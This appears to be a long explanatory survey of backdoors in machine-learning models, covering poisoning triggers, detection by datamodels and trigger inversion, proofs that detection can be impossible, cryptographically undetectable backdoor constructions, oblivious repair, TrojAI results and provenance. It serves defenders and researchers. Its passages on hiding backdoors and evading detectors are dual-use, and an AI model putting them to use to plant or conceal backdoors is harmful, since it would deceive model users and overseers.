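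They then ask how much a model learns from each additional example with the feature. Let g(k) be the average output on an image with the feature, for models whose training data contained exactly k other examples with it. The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the label given in the training set. For a poisoned image that is the attacker's label, so a high output means that the backdoor works. The strength of the feature is

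s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training picture of it helps a model a lot with that breed, whereas one more with sky in it changes very little.

To measure g(k) for a real trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one class. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and grouped the models by how many poisoned images they were trained on. The models' output on poisoned images rose steadily with this number, while their output on clean images stayed the same.

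Formally, the assumption is that for p poisoned examples, some fraction α and some gap δ > 0,

s(αp) for the trigger ≥ δ + s(αp) for any other feature with p examples

They justify it by what the attack requires. The trigger must not work without poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, and it must work with all of them, so g(p) is high. The strength must therefore be large somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's feature first.

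This reasoning does not establish at which k the trigger's strength is large, or that every natural feature is weaker at that k. For example, in one of the paper's experiments with 5% of the images poisoned, models trained on half the data had already learned the trigger completely, so another poisoned example added nothing and the measured strength was about zero. The poisoned examples became easy to identify again when the models were trained on only 30% of the data.

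### Finding the examples that support it

The defender doesn't know which feature is the trigger, so the method has to compare all possible features at once. It uses datamodels, which predict a network's output on an example z by adding up weights, one for each training example present. The strength of a feature is then approximately

average over all z with the feature of (mean weight of examples with it − mean weight of examples without it)

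Khaddaj and colleagues' method looks for the group of p training examples that most strongly support each other's labels. They prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough gap and the datamodels are accurate enough.

The proof assumes an exact search with a known p. In practice p is unknown, and a commercial solver needed several days for even a simplified version of the problem. The program therefore uses an approximate search, which the guarantee does not cover. It tries several group sizes, starts from random groups and swaps examples in and out as long as the value improves. Examples that often end up in the final groups get a high score, and the defender removes those with the highest scores.

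Khaddaj and colleagues tested the new method in eight settings on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. After they removed the tenth of the training set with the highest scores (a fifth in one setting) and retrained, this accuracy rose to between 83.1% and 85.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older defence based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight settings. But in the setting where 10% of the images were poisoned and kept their correct labels, the older defence reached only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new method.

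All eight training sets contained a backdoor. On a clean training set, the program would still remove a tenth of the examples, presumably those behind some strong natural feature, so its output can't be used to tell whether an attack took place. In these experiments, the program needed 100,000 trained models per setting. It also needs the complete training set, which the buyer of a finished model usually lacks.

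### Three definitions of a backdoor

Liu, Shen and colleagues, who developed Ex-Ray, call a backdoor implanted if someone tampered with the data or the model. They describe implanted backdoors as behaviour outside the natural distribution of the data. Natural backdoors follow from real differences between classes, and the researchers think nobody should blame a model's maker for them. These backdoors may reflect real ambiguity, as between cats and dogs, or a bias in the dataset.

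Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by what an attacker can do with it, whatever its origin. They still call backdoors that come from tampering "injected", in the same sense as Ex-Ray. The six researchers who wrote Ex-Ray also co-wrote the 2022 study.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the line between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial" without an added assumption. By their criterion, a defender should first look for the feature with the strongest effect. The 798 birthday-cake pictures in CC3M would then be candidates for removal, regardless of how they got there.

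Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "backdoor". Liu, Shen and colleagues would call the tennis ball a natural backdoor, Tao and colleagues would call it a backdoor if it works on most images, and Khaddaj and colleagues call it a feature that an attacker can use. All three groups could agree on how the ball affects the model and that no attacker put it into the training set.

A backdoor can be defined apart from the features in the data, by what someone did to the data. Whether someone pasted hats onto the images of cats is a fact, even if it can't be detected from any statistic of the finished dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues argue for a limit on what a defender can infer from the data alone.

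Other disagreements are factual and can be settled by experiments. One is whether attackers choose triggers that Ex-Ray can tell from the features separating two classes. For example, if the trigger is a hat and the user's sample of clean cats includes some with hats, Ex-Ray may count the hat among the features that distinguish cats and classify the trigger as natural.

The two papers that share authors differ in their definitions and also in their predictions about repair. Liu, Shen and colleagues call natural backdoors inevitable, whereas Tao and colleagues report that retraining can remove the ones they studied. Their MOTH experiment supports this for patches but not for composite triggers.

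### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that detection needs assumptions. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether a model's training set is clean or partly poisoned. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples and has to determine which kind of training set was used. A random guess is wrong half the time. A universal detector is one that keeps its error rate below some level α for every clean distribution and every attack, as long as the distribution of poisoned examples differs enough from that of clean ones.

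To prove that this is impossible, Pichler and colleagues make the task easier. They give the detector the training set itself and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. If the number of possible examples is infinite, even this detector does no better than guessing against some attack. If there are |X| possible examples, the number N of training examples must satisfy

N ≥ ½·log 2α + √(¼·(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1)·log(1/(2α)))

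Here β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, and β = 0 means they have no examples in common. With an overlap of at most 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, images the size of CIFAR-10's would require at least 10^3697 training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

The square root suggests a worst case in which clean data are spread evenly over all possible images, and poisoned data evenly over a random thousandth of them. The overlap is then only 0.001, but samples of the two kinds look the same until an image appears twice, which takes about as many draws as the square root of the number of images. Nearly all these images would be noise. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works for all data and attacks, but it leaves open how well detection works for stickers on photographs. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection works in specific scenarios.

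Pichler and colleagues also give an example closer to a real attack. A detector reduces each training example to a single number and checks whether these numbers have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows how the detector computes the number shifts the examples in a direction that leaves the distribution of the numbers unchanged, and flips the examples' labels. In a set of 150 examples poisoned at a rate of one half, a standard test found no significant deviation from the expected distribution (p = 0.24), although the poisoning had changed the classifier's decision boundary. They conclude that a detector's designers have to state which attacks it is meant to detect, and that researchers should assume that the attacker knows the detector.

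### Backdoors that cryptography hides

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves theorems about a different obstacle, which is that the information that would reveal the backdoor may be present but take too much computation to find. A malicious trainer produces a classifier and a secret key that lets her change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows at most as a power of the size of the problem, can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

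One theorem shows that a backdoor can be hidden in any kind of model, but only from users who are limited to submitting inputs and seeing the answers. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), as most cryptographers believe. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The trainer adds a component that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part and, if so, takes over the output. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer writes a valid signature into the input, for example in the last digits of its numerical values.

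A user who examines the weights might notice the added component, because the construction does not hide it. But she still cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing triggered inputs does not help her make new ones. Retraining may not remove the backdoor, because any network can be rebuilt at a similar size, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

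The other main theorem holds even if the user sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer of the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. She draws the gᵢ so that adding a secret vector s to the input shifts every gᵢ·x by close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. To anyone who doesn't know s, the gᵢ look like ordinary random vectors. Telling them apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers.

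The secret s is a universal perturbation in the sense used for image classifiers, since the trainer adds the same vector to every input. Its only protection is secrecy, because anyone who obtains a single input with and without the perturbation can subtract the original from the perturbed version to recover s and reuse it.

A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z). Ordinary image classifiers have many layers and training adjusts all of them, so neither result applies to them directly. In 2022, researchers did not know whether such a hidden backdoor could survive further training.

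Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that poisoned labels alone cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. If a model can learn which inputs are triggers by training on labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to implant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

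Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. The attackers' models learned to separate triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Under the other rule, the trigger depended on the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, and accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides.

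The result is little help to someone who downloads a model, because it applies to a defender who already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting a backdoor. A malicious supplier can do more than poison labels, because she also controls the random numbers and the weights.

### What a scan that finds nothing rules out

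A clean result from a trigger-inversion scan means only that the scan found no suspiciously small pattern. This is evidence against the backdoors that the scanner reliably detects in tests, such as a small fixed patch that works on all classes, but hardly any evidence against a trigger that the scanner's formula can't represent or that exceeds its size limit.

The signature construction shows how little a scan can reveal in the worst case. Suppose a scan of the backdoored model finds a pattern that sends most images to one class. No efficient search can find an input on which this model differs from the original, backdoor-free model, so the pattern must work just as well on the original, which makes it a natural trigger. Stronger optimisation or more clean images would produce other natural triggers, and the scanner might even flag the model correctly for a reason unrelated to its backdoor.

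These theorems do not show that such attacks are common, and a negative scan still lowers the probability of the simple attacks that researchers have studied most. How much it lowers the overall probability of a backdoor depends on how likely the supplier was to use one of those attacks, which we cannot learn from the model itself.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that she cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

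The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. We can compute x + y by choosing a random number u and using P to compute (x + u) + (y − u). This takes three calls to P, and all three are right more than half the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most frequent answer makes an error very unlikely, even if P always fails on x + y itself.

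Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To find the output for an input x*, the program picks two random points on a straight line with x*, runs the model on both and extrapolates from the results to x*. Each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed over all possible inputs, and the model is accurate on nearly all inputs, so it is very probably accurate at both points, whatever the attacker did at x*. The program repeats this several times and takes the median. The method needs no new training data, but small errors in the model can grow by a factor of roughly n, the number of values in each input, and an attacker can still shift the answer within that margin.

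They have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In each case they prove that the corrected output is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The proof assumes nothing about the attacker except that the model is accurate on average, which the user can check on a few random examples. It also assumes that the true relation between inputs and labels has the mathematical form the method is designed for.

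The earlier 2022 work on undetectable backdoors proposed averaging the model's outputs over random noise around the input x*. This neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model at points far from x*, where the attacker cannot influence the outputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

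These guarantees do not yet extend to photographs, because nobody has shown that the difference between, for example, a cat and a dog is close to a linear function or a simple polynomial of the pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. For image classifiers, the practical alternatives are retraining methods such as MOTH and I-BAU, which have no comparable proof that they remove the backdoor.

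## What a backdoor scan can tell the user of a third-party model

To judge whether a downloaded image classifier is safe, a user needs to know whether a small fixed pattern can control it and whether somebody tampered with it. Trigger inversion can answer the first question. The user can check a positive result by stamping the recovered pattern on images that the search did not use and counting how many the model assigns to the target class. If 90% of them go to that class, the model has the weakness, whether or not somebody tampered with it.

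Whether someone tampered with a model depends on what happened before the user received it. A scan gives only indirect evidence of this, because ordinary training and a malicious trainer can leave similar weaknesses. Neural Cleanse merges the question of tampering with the question of whether the finished model is vulnerable. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that someone trained into the network, but their test measures a property of the finished weights, namely how small a pattern can be and still redirect the model's predictions.

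### Four possible situations

The user sees only whether the scan found a suspiciously small pattern. Either result is possible whether or not somebody tampered with the model.

Even when a scan correctly flags a model as backdoored, the pattern it finds may not be the attacker's trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which the TrojAI testers computed small patches for poisoned traffic-sign models and examined those that succeeded more than 80% of the time. When the signs came from one of the attacker's victim classes, 73% of these patches made the model assign them to the attacker's target class. For signs from other classes, only 18% led to a class the attacker had chosen. A user who retrains the model to ignore a patch that led to some other class could leave the implanted backdoor intact.

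If the model is clean, the user sees the same kind of result. She can still conclude that the pattern works, but she would be wrong to accuse the supplier. The success rate helps somewhat to tell the two cases apart. Excluding patches that had rediscovered an implanted trigger, none of the testers' small patches on the signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the organisers had built their triggers to work almost always. Reese and colleagues conclude that implanted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". But all these models classified traffic signs, and many had been adversarially trained. The patch that Tao and colleagues computed for an ordinary VGG16 network fooled it on 94% of ImageNet pictures, about as often as the best stickers worked in the original stop-sign attack.

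A scan that finds nothing in a tampered model has missed the backdoor. The trigger may be too large, or of a kind that the scanner's formula cannot represent. An attacker can also settle for a backdoor that works only some of the time, which is enough if he can try repeatedly or if many people use the model. The TrojAI testers tried existing detectors on poisoned models that the organisers had left out of the competition because their triggers were too weak. The results differed between two kinds of model:

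- On question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well as before. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, although the triggers scored mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where the official models had to exceed 0.75.
- On large language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test. On 12 models with weaker triggers their results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

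In the remaining case, the model is clean and the scan finds nothing. Someone may still be able to fool the model without a small pattern. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings and installations in aerial photographs. If the training pictures of schools often include a soccer field and those of military bases rarely do, the model may mistake a base with a soccer field for a school. An army that knew this could build a soccer field on its base to disguise it from the model.

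The researchers looked for such weaknesses in a network trained on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. Its error rate on military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. They had picked the most striking of many time windows, which exaggerates the figure, but chance alone would hardly produce a gap that large. Trigger inversion would not detect this weakness, because there is no pattern to stamp on the image.

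### How often a flagged model is really backdoored

The probability that a flagged model was tampered with depends on how common tampering is among the models scanned. As an invented example, suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, 1% of them have an implanted backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of the backdoors. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models. If it also flags 10% of the 9,900 clean ones, it raises 990 false alarms, so only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, or 8.3%, have an implanted backdoor. With a false alarm rate of 40%, close to that of ABS on the polygon models of TrojAI round 2, it raises 3,960 false alarms and the share falls to 2.2%.

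The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after a positive scan = odds before × detection rate / false alarm rate

In the first case, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99. A positive scan multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which gives 1 to 11. The next table applies the rule to other starting odds, with a detection rate of 90%.

| Models with an implanted backdoor | Share among flagged models, 10% false alarms | Share among flagged models, 40% false alarms | Share among unflagged models, 10% false alarms |
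|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 69% | 36% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% | 10% |

The last row resembles a competition in which half the models are backdoored. Nine out of ten alarms are correct there, so the scanner looks much more trustworthy than it would in a repository where tampering is rare. In a repository where only 1% of models are backdoored, a scanner that detects 90% of backdoors would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. Ex-Ray, the filter for natural triggers, had a 72% detection rate and a 3.4% false alarm rate on the round 2 polygon models. At those rates, 17% of the models it flagged in such a repository would be backdoored.

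A negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.11%, assuming that the scanner detects 90% of the backdoors attackers actually use. If half of those backdoors use triggers that the scanner flags no more often than it flags clean models, it misses 50 backdoors instead of 10. The probability after a negative result is then about 0.6%, which is more than half the original risk.

These calculations count every alarm on a clean model as false, which is correct if the user wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. Many of the same alarms would be correct as warnings that a small pattern can make the model misclassify inputs. Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor, broadly defined, in all 56 ordinary models they examined. If nearly every model has one, a user learns little from finding one in a particular model. A more useful comparison between two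 models is how small the patterns are and how often they work.

### What the TrojAI programme achieved

TrojAI tested detectors under conditions close to those faced by a user with a finished model. It focused on detection after training because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data. NIST, the US standards institute, built many of the test models and ran the competitors' detectors on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet. IARPA posted each round's results on a public leaderboard.

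Reese and colleagues report how well trigger inversion performed in 17 rounds. For image classifiers, object detectors and most text models, the best AUC in each round was between 0.86 and 0.96. It reached 1.00 on models trained to act in a simple game world and on large language models, but only 0.71 on models that examine network traffic. These figures do not give the false alarm rate at the threshold a user would choose.

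The detectors were also scored on models much like those the teams had practised on. The testers ran the detectors from each of three successive image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from the other rounds. Another team's February detectors did not work well on models from the two earlier rounds, but some of a third team's February detectors also performed well on the August models. Several detectors were much more accurate on the public training models than on the hidden ones, a sign that they had partly memorised the examples.

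Many detectors in the programme still worked well when the network architecture changed, but they were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. A supplier may not publish these settings, so a user can't easily tell whether a detector will work on her model.

Combining several detectors helps, but only to a point, because many detectors can misclassify the same clean model. In two rounds that the testers analysed closely, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team. But over the first twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean test models (7%) were each misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share ranged from 1% to 14% between rounds. If a vote among detectors caught every backdoor but flagged 7% of clean models, only about 12% of the flagged models in the invented repository would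 be backdoored.

Towards the end, the teams also worked on detecting backdoors from a single model with little data, which is what most users need. One of the most successful methods trains several new "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then compares the sizes of certain values in the original and its students. A backdoor tends to make these sizes differ. Reese and colleagues describe this kind of detection as theoretically very hard, especially if the attacker hides the backdoor with cryptography.

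Removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem. To compare repairs, the organisers defined a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success that the repair removes) × (share of the model's accuracy that it keeps)

A repair scores 0.86 if it removes 90% of the attack's success and keeps 95% of the model's accuracy. On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52, while a method from SRI that corrects the network's internal activations scored above 0.9. SRI trained its method on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few users have such a collection. According to Reese and colleagues, a defender can't be certain that nothing remains even after a successful repair.

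### Access, images and computing time

Trigger inversion in the style of Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights, because the search follows gradients through the network. A user who can only send images to a company's server and read the outputs cannot run this search. The user also needs correctly labelled clean images. For Ex-Ray, Liu, Shen and colleagues assume a small set that covers every class, because its filter compares two classes and needs examples of both.

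A scan takes longer when the model has more classes. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for their face recognition network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. At the same speed, a model with ten classes would take under two and a half minutes. To find triggers with a single victim class, a scan of the face network would have to search more than 1.6 million pairs of classes, which would take about nine months on the same machine.

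Later scanners avoid much of this work by first narrowing down the suspicious classes. On the TrojAI models, ABS and Ex-Ray together took a little over seven minutes per model. Universal litmus patterns take a fraction of a second, but the defender first has to train them on hundreds of clean and backdoored models. TrojAI's test server originally gave each submission one GPU with 32 GB of memory, ten CPU cores and 128 GB of RAM, which a company or university group can afford. Scanning large language models takes more computation. When the testers measured how well detectors found weak backdoors in them, they ran only each team's best detector because the runs took so long.

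### Models without a fixed list of classes

Some models have no fixed list of classes for a scanner to work through. CLIP compares a picture with any descriptions the user supplies, so an attacker can choose a whole phrase as the target. A scanner cannot run a separate search for every possible phrase.

*InverTune*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, uses a universal perturbation to find the target first. Let E(x) be the numbers by which the model represents picture x, T(k) those for description k, and y the correct description. The paper describes the perturbation r as the one that maximises the average over many pictures of

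[highest similarity of E(x + r) to any T(k) with k ≠ y] − [similarity of E(x + r) to T(y)]

while keeping the size of r below a limit. The formula moves pictures away from their correct descriptions but does not specify where they should go, so the optimiser can take the easiest route. In a backdoored model, that route often leads to the attacker's phrase. *InverTune* then compares how similar the pictures are to each description with and without the perturbation, and takes the description that gained the most as the likely target.

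In CLIP's representation of images, pictures with the universal perturbation and pictures with the implanted trigger form separate clusters, and neither merges with ordinary pictures of the target. But both come close to the same description in the space that images and text share. The perturbation can therefore reveal the target without reproducing the trigger.

Once it has a target, *InverTune* runs a single trigger inversion. The objective rewards closeness to the target description and penalises large triggers, visible changes and large shifts in the picture's representation. *InverTune* then finds groups of neurons that respond differently to pictures with and without the recovered trigger, and retrains only those. This cut the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model, from 98.36% to 0.49%. Across six attacks, accuracy on clean images fell by about 3% on average.

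These are good results for repair, but they are weaker evidence that someone tampered with the model. Universal perturbations push images towards a few labels in clean networks too, so the procedure would probably identify a likely target even if nobody had planted a backdoor. The formula also takes the highest similarity over a set of descriptions, so the search could identify the wrong target if none of them is close to the attacker's phrase.

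Searches of text models also turn up working triggers that nobody planted. Besides the word "tomatoes", Tao and colleagues found the phrase "compelling refreshing refreshing", which could make an ordinary sentiment classifier label a negative review positive. These are words of praise, so the trigger resembles the junco patch, which fools an image model with real features of the target class. In models that write text, the nearest equivalent is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. Reese and colleagues note that models without special protection tend to share jailbreaks, whereas each backdoored model has its own triggers. A phrase that works on several unrelated models is therefore less likely to be an implant, unless the attacker chose it because it already worked.

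### What to do with a flagged model

Researchers disagree about how much the origin of a trigger should matter to the user. Liu, Shen and colleagues would reject a model with an implanted backdoor but tolerate one whose backdoor is natural, with precautions. They propose that suppliers publish figures on how similar a model's classes are. A user who knew from these figures that a bird classifier barely separates hummingbirds from juncos would expect a small trigger between the two and would not take it for an attack. But the supplier is the party under suspicion, so a careful user would have to measure the similarity herself.

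They also point out that a trigger's origin can guide repair. Retraining can hardly remove a natural trigger between two classes that look alike, but better training data could help if the classes look quite different to people.

Tao and colleagues argue that both kinds of backdoor "can be equally exploited", whatever their origin, and that an attacker needs only the model and a few images to exploit a natural one. They suggest making hardening (retraining the model to resist small triggers) a standard part of training, just as programmers routinely guard against memory errors.

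The second position is convincing about the recovered pattern when a model's weights are public, because anyone can download the model and compute the pattern. Keeping the weights private would make computing the pattern harder, but CleanSheet's triggers fooled models that the attacker had never seen.

A trigger's origin still matters because an implanted backdoor is also evidence about the supplier. Someone who planted one trigger may have planted others that the scan missed, or interfered with the software that came with the model, and a repair aimed at the recovered pattern would fix neither problem. Users can therefore reasonably reject a model if there is strong evidence of tampering, and repair it or limit its use if the trigger is probably natural. However, a scan alone seldom provides strong evidence of tampering.

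Rejecting a model can also be difficult. Wang and colleagues mention users who depend on one supplier's model to build their own, and others whose task is so unusual that nobody else offers a model for it. A user without the original training data may be unable to train a replacement. For these users, repair may be the only option.

### What provenance adds

Provenance is the record of where a model came from, including who trained it, on what data and with what software, and who has had access to the file since. It bears directly on whether the model was tampered with, which a scan can only address indirectly. Provenance also changes the starting odds in the base-rate calculation. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a model that scans positive has a 0.9% probability of containing an implanted backdoor if one in a thousand models from similar suppliers has been tampered with, and a 69% probability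 if one in five has.

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to check provenance, select data carefully, filter inputs and monitor the model in use, because no single safeguard is enough. They also recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. They consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

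Several incidents and experiments show how an honest supplier can end up distributing a compromised model. Some large image collections are spread over many web domains. When a domain's registration expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures that developers still download from it. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found weaknesses at Hugging Face, a widely used model repository, that gave them access to other customers' private models and could have allowed an intruder to alter them. Insiders are also a risk; according to press reports, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of the company's models by changing its code.

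A user can check that nobody has altered a model since its release by comparing the file with a digital fingerprint that the supplier publishes through a separate channel. This check can't detect poisoned training data. Tracing that would require a list of the data's sources and a fingerprint of each version. Neither record rules out a dishonest trainer, because in one of the theoretical constructions of an undetectable backdoor, the trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers.

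Good records can't show that a model is hard to fool, either. The VGG16 network with the 94% patch came from the official PyTorch website, and Tao and colleagues had no reason to think anybody had tampered with it.
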